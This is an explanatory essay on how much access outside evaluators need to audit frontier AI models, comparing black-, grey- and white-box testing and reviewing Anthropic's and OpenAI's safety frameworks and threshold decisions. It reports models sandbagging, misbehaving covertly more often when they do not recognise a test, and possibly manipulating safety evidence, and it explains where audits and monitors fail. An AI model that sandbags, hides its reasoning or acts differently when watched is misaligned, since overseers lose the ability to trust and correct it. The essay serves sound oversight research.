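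With an ordinary chat connection, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised that to 58%. It removed the usual chat format and had the model continue many different texts written by a second AI model. The five white-box tools did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On models that had received the more effective training against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two points.

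The agent often failed to make good use of the tools' output. One white-box tool pointed to concepts related to programming contests in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A skilled person might have done better. In another case, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, 8 with the same white-box tool, and 15 with two of the black-box tools.

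This is good evidence against the idea that an auditor who can see a model's internals will automatically find more. It is weaker evidence for giving outsiders only the access customers get, because the best black-box tools needed functions that an ordinary chat window lacks. The agent also had no tool for fine-tuning the model it was investigating, and fine-tuning worked best for both Che and Taylor.

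Together, the experiments make a much stronger case for letting outsiders retrain a model than for other kinds of deeper access. Retraining, which counts as grey-box access if the developer allows it in a limited form, is very good at exposing suppressed or withheld abilities. Reading a model's activations has helped less consistently. This makes it harder to balance scrutiny against security, because experts in the RUSI paper rated the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access overall.

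### Models that recognise a test

An evaluation is only useful if the model behaves in much the same way after release. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness has become the main reason to give outside evaluators white-box access, at least when they are looking for deception and other behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control.

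Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test. Such remarks appeared in the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, according to Apollo's summary of their system cards, the reports developers publish alongside new models.

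A model's remarks about being tested don't show that it would have acted differently otherwise. To find out, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, and measured how often it misbehaved covertly. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it. A customer can't run this experiment, because it requires permission to rewrite the model's reasoning partway through.

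A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Apollo reports that Anthropic found signs of this in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned that it might be in a test in only 0.8%. Anthropic later used a tool that translates activations into ordinary language, and the translations showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, even though the model never mentioned it explicitly. The accuracy of such translations is hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what a model has recognised.

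When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview that are linked to recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became somewhat more common. An outsider who only reads the models' answers would not know that the ordinary test had made them look better than they were.

Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results, which is a stronger claim than the figures support. In the o3 experiment, the effect understated the misbehaviour but didn't conceal it, since even the lower rate of 13.2% would have alerted a tester to a serious problem. But Apollo is right that someone with black-box access can't tell how large the effect is for a particular model. Apollo's strongest evidence comes from work done by or with the developers, which shows that the companies already have the methods.

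### What querying can establish

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit, though not always enough. Queries show how the actual system behaves, regardless of its internals, and carry less risk than deeper access. The same querying methods also work on any model, however its developer built it, whereas a probe has to be retrained for each new model.

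Evaluators who see a model break into a well-defended test network even once don't need its activations to know that it can. The limits of querying apply to reassuring results, so they matter less for a model that has plainly crossed a threshold than for one whose developer says it has not.

Evaluators can do much better black-box testing than a customer could. Besides testing a helpful-only model, evaluators who can turn off the safety filters can estimate how much protection the filters give, as Charnock and colleagues note. This partly answers Casper's complaint that evaluators can't test components separately. Reading the full chain of thought gives evaluators a better chance of telling a refusal or a half-hearted attempt from a real inability. With more time, they can also design tests that look less like tests.

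But a helpful-only model may still sandbag. Training a model not to refuse removes its open refusals. When Taylor's blue team trained the sandbagging models this way, the models' scores fell on most tests.

The chain of thought is a useful source of evidence that may not last. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) thought it gave developers a rare opportunity to spot an intention to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would go undetected and that the opportunity might be fragile. Readable and reliable reasoning is among the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected.

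This may be a reason to rely more on internals, but interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour, is still immature. After their game had ended, Taylor and colleagues used tools that break activations down into recognisable concepts. They found some suspicious concepts in the two sandbagging models, but remained divided on whether this would have helped the blue team. The ordinary version of Llama, which was not sandbagging, also showed strong signs of a concept related to refusing unethical requests, on tests where it had refused nothing. An auditor could easily have mistaken that for evidence of sandbagging. Internals may also become harder to read. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 interviews with experts, counts internals among five sources of evidence about a model and concludes that the foundations of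 current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes.

The models in these experiments were also far less capable than those that companies place near their highest thresholds. Che used a model with 8 billion weights. The sandbaggers and most of the AuditBench results came from versions of a single model with 70 billion, released in 2024, and in each case the researchers had planted the flaw. It is unclear which way this biases the results. A planted flaw may be easier to find because it leaves a neat, separate trace, or harder because a model trained directly to sandbag never has to reason about it in writing, where someone could notice. The experiments are good evidence that querying can fail badly, but they don't show how often it fails on models like Mythos or GPT-6 Astra.

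### Which claims need which access

The kind of access outsiders have to a model limits what their tests can show about its safety. Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors should always disclose what access they had. The table below sorts some common safety claims by the least access that could support them. White-box access can support every claim that grey-box access can, and grey-box access can support every claim that black-box access can.

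| Claim | Least access that could support it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "The model can do this dangerous thing." | Black-box | Very little, if the test was realistic |
| "On queries like these, it gives a harmful answer less than 3 times in 10,000." | Black-box, with at least 10,000 queries | Whether real users' queries are similar, and whether the model recognised the test |
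| "The safeguards withstood a month of expert attacks." | Black-box | Whether a better attack exists |
| "The chance of this exact harmful answer is one in a billion." | Grey-box, with output probabilities | The chance of the same advice in other words |
| "The model lacks this knowledge and is not just declining to use it." | Grey-box, with fine-tuning | Whether different or longer training would bring it out |
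| "The low score is not due to sandbagging." | Grey-box, with fine-tuning on correct answers | Tasks for which nobody can supply a correct answer |
| "The model behaves just as well when it does not think it is being tested." | White-box, to find and suppress signs of awareness | Whether the method found all of them |
| "A gradient-guided search found no prompt that defeats the safeguards." | White-box | Prompts that the search missed |
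| "The model has no hidden goals." | None at present, though white-box access adds evidence | Most of it |

Even with full access to a model's weights, evaluators cannot tell whether the company released the version they tested, whether staff fixed the flaws that earlier testers reported, or who is using a more capable version inside the company and under what supervision. To find out, they would also need access to the company, through records, logs and interviews.

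## What outside scrutiny do companies' safety frameworks promise once a threshold is crossed?

Outsiders need a company's cooperation to find out which version of a model it released, or who is using a stronger one internally. A frontier safety framework is an obvious place to promise that cooperation. In their frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI make fairly firm promises about security and limits on users. Their promises about outside evaluation are weaker, and most leave the decision to the company.

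### What changes at a threshold

Two of the three documents compared in the table are OpenAI's. The Preparedness Framework is the company's own safety policy, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, 2025 | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework |
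|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections | Requires controls "meeting High standard"; access "must be strictly limited" | "Appropriate security mitigations", such as encrypted weights and screened staff |
| Restricted use | Classifiers for general users, with exemptions for trusted ones | Safeguards before a High model's release, and during a Critical model's development | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
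| Outside tests of the model | By "external parties as appropriate" | By third parties "when available and feasible", if OpenAI thinks the deployment warrants it | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" |
| Outside review of the company's reasoning | Required if two conditions both hold | Internal safety advisers "may opt to get independent expert opinion" | Experts' recommendations "as available and appropriate" |

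Other companies' frameworks, including Google DeepMind's, also concentrate on security and restricted use.

Even the firmer promises have limits. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic expects its biological safeguards to keep working but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

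OpenAI's framework is also changing. In the 2025 version, the company said it would halt development of any Critical model until it had specified the safeguards and security such a model needs. It had no Critical model then and expected to update the framework before it got one. Two weeks after announcing a rewrite of the framework, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, described the safeguards it required. At the end of September, the company was still "working on a framework" to codify its newer practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

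### When OpenAI would bring in outsiders

Under the 2025 framework, every model that might cross a threshold undergoes automated tests. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may include laboratory studies, experts who try to get dangerous help from the model, or an independent evaluator.

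An outside evaluator is therefore more likely to be involved when it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold than when it clearly has. The group can send a model that scores far above the threshold on OpenAI's biology tests straight to the safeguards stage, because it is clearly dangerous, but a model that scores close to the threshold might need a deep dive.

That is a reasonable way to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but once it has, people need to know whether its safeguards work. OpenAI promises to have third parties test the safeguards if it decides that the deployment warrants this and "if high quality third-party testing is available". It links greater danger to more outside testing only as an option, saying that it "may seek this out in particular" for models above the High threshold.

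The framework also does not specify how much access outside evaluators would get. For its own tests, OpenAI commits to using a version of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best tools and settings available. It does not promise outsiders that version or permission to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning was the best way to expose hidden abilities in the experiments by Che, Taylor and their colleagues. OpenAI says that opening a model to fine-tuning can require a new risk assessment, and that it might vary this permission from user to user. A researcher with no special agreement could therefore lose the ability to fine-tune a model just when it becomes dangerous.

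OpenAI is much firmer about outside checks on its security. For High models, it requires third-party auditors to validate its security controls regularly, without making this conditional on feasibility. Their audits examine how well OpenAI protects the model and reveal little about what the model can do.

### How Anthropic's safety levels worked

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy tied thresholds to security more rigidly. When a model crossed certain capability thresholds, the company had to meet its ASL-3 standard for security, deployment, or both. It committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Under Anthropic's October 2024 plans for ASL-3, several people would have to approve access to the weights, and permission would be temporary. The company's own researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights.

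The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework added input from outside experts on the company's assessments of capabilities and safeguards, but it did not increase outside scrutiny at higher safety levels. Testers could still have access at those levels. A system open to the general public had to withstand intensive attempts to break its safeguards. For safety testing, internal use and sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic instead required a combination of access controls and monitoring.

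In May 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that, for biological weapons, the main danger was large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that worked on everything than through theft. It concluded that the few employees capable of stealing the model did not change the risk much. If so, a handful of carefully vetted outside evaluators should not change it much either.

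The same reasoning may not hold for more capable models. For AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers protect against malicious employees with the highest level of access, as well as contractors and the chief executive. An evaluator working inside the company would presumably face the same controls.

### What changed in version 3

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which are more demanding. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, for example, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. Its recommendation to the industry would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's scale. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry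 recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic gives two main reasons. The first is that the risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened. The second reason is that it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

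Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone is about to have a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match their safety. Anthropic expects to often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies.

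Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the change abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company could not provide enough assurance about risk, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic can do much more to raise the industry's standards if it stays at the frontier.

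Calvin is right about what Anthropic gave up. Whether giving it up was wise depends on how other companies would have reacted to a pause, which nobody has tested. But competition is a much weaker reason to limit outside evaluation than to avoid pausing alone, which may lose a company its place at the frontier. Letting three vetted evaluators fine-tune a model takes some staff time and creates some risk of a leak, and a company can do it whether or not its competitors do.

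Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In them, Anthropic sets out its evidence, safeguards and reasons for thinking that the benefits of its models justify the risks. In some cases, it must have outsiders review the full version of the report.

### How Anthropic's external review works

Anthropic says it will "work toward" regular outside review of its Risk Reports and calls the practice an experiment, because there are no established organisations or procedures for it. A review is required only when a report meets two conditions.

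The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In Anthropic's example, AI normally advances ninefold in a year, measured by a combination of computing power and efficiency, so doubling the speed means two years of progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

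In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that steady progress does not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, this part of the test would not trigger a review if AI tools kept progress at ninefold a year, when it would have been only threefold had people done all the research.

Another condition is that the public version of the report is "significantly redacted", meaning it leaves out information a reasonable safety researcher would consider important, so that someone reading only that version could not meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions are right. The report meets this condition if the chief executive, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board) or the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee responsible for carrying out the policy) thinks it does.

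Requiring both conditions makes some sense, because if Anthropic publishes nearly everything, any expert can review the report without an invitation. But the first condition excludes many dangerous models. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would require ASL-3 protections but no outside review. The policy has no threshold for cybersecurity, so the skill that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview could not trigger a review by itself.

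The Long-Term Benefit Trust can fill this gap. Since April 2026, it has been able to request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, whatever the model can do. Anthropic must then carry out the review, though it may be private. Outsiders who are worried about a model have no right to start a review themselves.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust must approve the choice. Reviewers need experience in evaluating dangerous capabilities and must know how such tests can mislead. Neither they nor the people they report to may have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. These conditions are hard to meet in a small field where many evaluators rely on the companies'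 goodwill for access.

The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic may remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and it may not remove material merely because it is sensitive. It can divide the report among several reviewers by expertise, as long as at least one of them sees each section. It expects to spend some time answering their questions.

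Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must address whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, which of its main claims they dispute, and what would reduce the risks further. They also assess whether Anthropic's reasons for its redactions are good, whether the redactions balance its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the hidden material matters to their disagreements. They can publish their concerns as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

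A critical review may currently come too late to stop a release, though it could still lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards or restrict the model afterwards. By the time the board gets the report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it and decided whether the company's plans for the model are acceptable. The reviewers' comments could arrive 37 days later. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback on a draft, and it hopes eventually to finish the full review before the board sees the report.

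Under the rule, a model that Anthropic releases between Risk Reports could also go months without compulsory review. If the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its risks at release, but this analysis is separate from the Risk Reports, and the rule covers only those reports.

### What a reviewer can learn from a report

This rule gives reviewers unusually full information about the model, which evaluators often lack, but it does not let them query the model. Anthropic would have to arrange that separately.

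Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of what reviewers would read. Its assessment of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, rests on eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A reviewer could check whether the tests in the report support this claim, and might notice that Anthropic had left out an important test. But the reviewer would need access to the model to run that test, for instance by fine-tuning the model on correct answers to see whether it had been sandbagging.

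Anthropic lists related weaknesses in the same report: its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and evaluation awareness might be more widespread. A careful reader can judge how much these doubts should matter but can't resolve them.

Reading a company's argument closely is still useful. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned a risk report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Experts who spend an afternoon on an argument may find a bad inference that weeks of testing would miss.

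The limits of reviewing only a written report become more serious at the threshold that makes review compulsory. Anthropic expects that by then AI systems might be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments, and might be good enough at deception to manipulate the evidence. It recommends that developers consider that much of the key evidence may be suspect. Reviewers who receive only the report would have to rely on that evidence without being able to check it.

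Anthropic commits to one other outside check, which applies regardless of what its models can do. About once a year, it will pay a third party to review whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could find that a Risk Report was late, but would not assess whether the report's conclusions were right.

### What OpenAI has offered outside its framework

In September 2026, OpenAI published principles for outside safety assessors that go well beyond its 2025 framework. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants several assessors to examine its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and it includes the argument's assumptions and the remaining risk. The assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions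 in the safety case, and whether the training rewarded deception.

OpenAI also wants assessors to have grey-box access when they test whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks and stop the model from giving dangerous help in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's review rule guarantees only documents and answers. In November OpenAI started placing assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

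These plans also change when scrutiny would begin. The safety cases that outsiders would examine cover training, evaluation, internal deployment and release. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise organises safeguards by stage, from isolated test environments during research to protections against misuse after release. If outside assessment followed the same stages, it could start before anyone decided that a model had crossed a threshold.

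But a company can abandon principles and pilots more easily than a framework. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and it could end the pilot without breaking any promise in the 2025 text.

### Do the frameworks require less outside access?

Once a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic and OpenAI require tighter control over access in general, which affects some outsiders much more than others. Neither company says in its framework that outside researchers must get less access.

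OpenAI limits access to its systems according to people's jobs and what they need to know. This rule could let an evaluator hired to look for hidden behaviour see a model's activations, since the work may well require it. For unreleased models, OpenAI lets only authorised personnel use interfaces to the model's parameters, and it limits and monitors their use. An outsider could get access with special permission. Anthropic can exempt trusted users from its classifiers. An academic with an ordinary account gets none of these exceptions. Crossing a threshold therefore tends to leave fewer outsiders with useful access by default, and the company decides whom to trust with deeper access.

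When Anthropic tightened secrecy around its Risk Reports in July 2026, it kept the rule that outside reviewers must see everything the law allows. It stopped promising to share unredacted reports with all employees who have regular clearance and promised to share them with at least 200 instead, so a reviewer could read sensitive material that many employees cannot.

The frameworks permit this kind of access but rarely require it. OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't allow the company to release a High model without the security controls it specifies, but does allow a release without outside evaluation if OpenAI decides that none is feasible.

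## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed, and how does that affect outside scrutiny?

A developer decides whether a suitable evaluator is available, and it also writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic's own experts draft its risk assessment. Under the company's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" of whether the assessment is adequate, and the officer also makes the judgement calls about what the policy means. OpenAI leaves the decision to its internal Safety Advisory Group.

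Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold leaves a lot of room for judgement. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has done so, and that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Careful people can disagree about the same results, and if the outcome affects the people deciding, their interests may determine the decision in a close case.

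### What a company gains from each answer

A company that wants outsiders to see less of its model can gain a respectable reason to tighten access by declaring that the model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders who can't examine the model will struggle to dispute the declaration.

A company can also benefit from denying that a model has crossed a threshold, because it avoids the cost of stronger protections. At Anthropic, the company also avoids an outside review, which is required only if the company itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

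The better-documented examples are of a company denying that its models have crossed the threshold. Anthropic concluded in February 2026, and again in August, that its models had not. METR criticised how Anthropic had supported the February conclusion and how it had presented the August one to the public. But Anthropic had given METR confidential material and let it review both reports, although the company's own finding meant that the rule didn't require this, so these examples don't show that it was trying to avoid a review.

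So far, the concern that a company might declare a threshold crossed to keep examiners out rests on an argument about incentives. GPT-6 Astra is a partial example, because OpenAI's limits on the model's strongest cybersecurity functions shut out many people with honest uses for them. But OpenAI also began placing outside assessors inside the company that autumn, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to escape scrutiny.

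A company may have a commercial reason to declare that its models have crossed a threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Investors who accept that plan might welcome news that it is working.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

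Anthropic's decisions about this threshold during 2026 are an unusually well-documented example of how a company judges itself.

On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then called AI R&D-4, roughly the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to identify the most pressing risks from models with goals of their own and explain how it had reduced them. The company admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". So it didn't rely on those assessments alone. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had already promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

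METR's review of Anthropic's February Risk Report showed more clearly how subjective the decision was. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer show whether it was below the threshold. The determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In the summary of its review, published in May, METR (2026) said the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such surveys unreliably, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's other main objection was that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, well before fully automating it.

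METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research. Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk, but its report did not adequately support that conclusion.

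#### Rewording the test

Meanwhile, Anthropic was changing the threshold. Version 3.0 of its policy, from late February, included a test of whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace and said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance.

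By July the test had become more detailed. For it to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

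The difference between pace and productivity is large. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, ninefold progress comes from a threefold gain in computing power multiplied by a threefold gain in the efficiency of its methods. If computing power still grows threefold, 81-fold progress requires a 27-fold gain in efficiency, which is three years of normal efficiency gains in one year.

Researchers would have to speed up by even more than that because they also need computing power to test their ideas, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen its confidential evidence. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.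 Cotra therefore estimates that AI would have to make researchers about four to nine times as productive to double the overall pace, and perhaps ten times to keep it there as good ideas become harder to find.

So a company could pass the productivity version of the test long before it passed the version Anthropic chose. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). People voted with emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

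Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to alter inconvenient thresholds. The April change could be an example, since it ruled out the easier test. But the threshold exists because rapid improvement in AI could quickly bring on every other danger, so there is good reason to measure the pace of improvement itself rather than how productive researchers feel. Anthropic also later declared that it had met the harder test.

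#### The August report and METR's review

The August Risk Report covered models up to 15 July. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, and AI had significantly sped up the company's research, though Anthropic believed it had not yet doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic concluded that its models did not meet the threshold, but was less confident than before. The models it assessed included one it called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

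Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version of the report than in the public one. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the early warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from the private report's figures that research was moving 1.97 times as fast as before. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned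 towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such figure, as a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows. Most of the METR team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times, according to Brinsa. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the main estimate was 1.9 times, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 that covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

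Deciding whether the threshold has been crossed also requires a judgement about what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR estimated subjectively that by October AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase, but Anthropic's own staff did not agree on an answer. Reasonable people could therefore disagree by months about when the threshold was crossed. Cotra read METR's public report the day after it came out and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

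#### Two answers in two days

Anthropic first announced its change of mind to investors, in a prospectus that had to warn them about risks to its business before it sold shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models.

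In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, however, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (quoted in Zinner). It added that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers. METR (2026), which had tested an early version in September, also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. For that test, METR had only a query interface and some information from Anthropic, and Anthropic could edit the summary.

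Zinner points out that both documents can be right, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go. Basing a determination on expectations also lets a company act sooner, since a speedup in research shows up in benchmark scores only after it has produced new models. But outsiders are even less able to check a forecast than a measurement. Zinner notes that the filing did not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions.

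### Does a forecast trigger a review?

It is unclear from Anthropic's policy whether the November determination brings any model under the review rule. The rule covers "highly capable" models, and a model counts as one "if we conclude that it crosses the threshold". Anthropic has concluded that the threshold is met, but it is much less clear that it has concluded that any particular model crosses it.

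On a narrow reading, the rule does not yet require a review. It refers to a model, but the determination is based on models that don't exist yet or that Anthropic has not yet put into use, and the company has said that its newest released model does not qualify. Review would then become compulsory only when a Risk Report covered a model that Anthropic judged to have crossed the threshold.

A broader reading fits the rest of the policy better. Anthropic says that the threshold is intended to reflect its definition of highly capable models, and that it can meet the threshold by expecting a doubling. "Pace of progress" describes a series of models and the company that builds them, not a single model. If a review always required a finding about one model alone, the test of pace could hardly ever trigger a review, and the word "expect" would have almost no effect.

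The policy also has a table of what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold. The entry for automated research includes publishing Risk Reports "subject to external review" by at least one disinterested expert, and does not mention redactions or highly capable models. That seems to favour a review now, but according to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The table is therefore evidence of what Anthropic intended, but it does not add to the duties in the rule itself.

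According to Zinner, the 10 November filing dropped an earlier sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The deletion does not establish that Anthropic has now designated one. The company said it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more, so whether a model has crossed it remains open. If people inside the company disagree about the rule, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides, and the same officer also approves the Risk Reports that the reviewers would examine.

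Even the broader reading would not bring reviewers in immediately. The rule applies to Risk Reports, and the next one is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed. But a forecast about future models may not trigger that deadline, and the separate analysis does not require outside review.

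### Why developers want to keep the decision

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else. Including unreleased models made a big difference to estimates of Anthropic's pace of progress. Someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, although people inside the companies had been warning of one.

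But the company's knowledge did not always lead to a timely decision. Anthropic acknowledged that it recognized an earlier acceleration only afterwards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also disclosed in the August report that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges in contractors' chats over eleven months, and it downgraded its own February safety verdict. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing mistakes like these, but outsiders might have found them sooner.

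Developers can also point out that they sometimes decide against their own commercial interests. OpenAI did so in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as High capability in biology as a precaution and turned on the safeguards for that level. Such safeguards take work to build and sometimes block harmless questions. If outsiders treated every precautionary declaration as proof of danger, or as an excuse for secrecy, companies would have less reason to make them.

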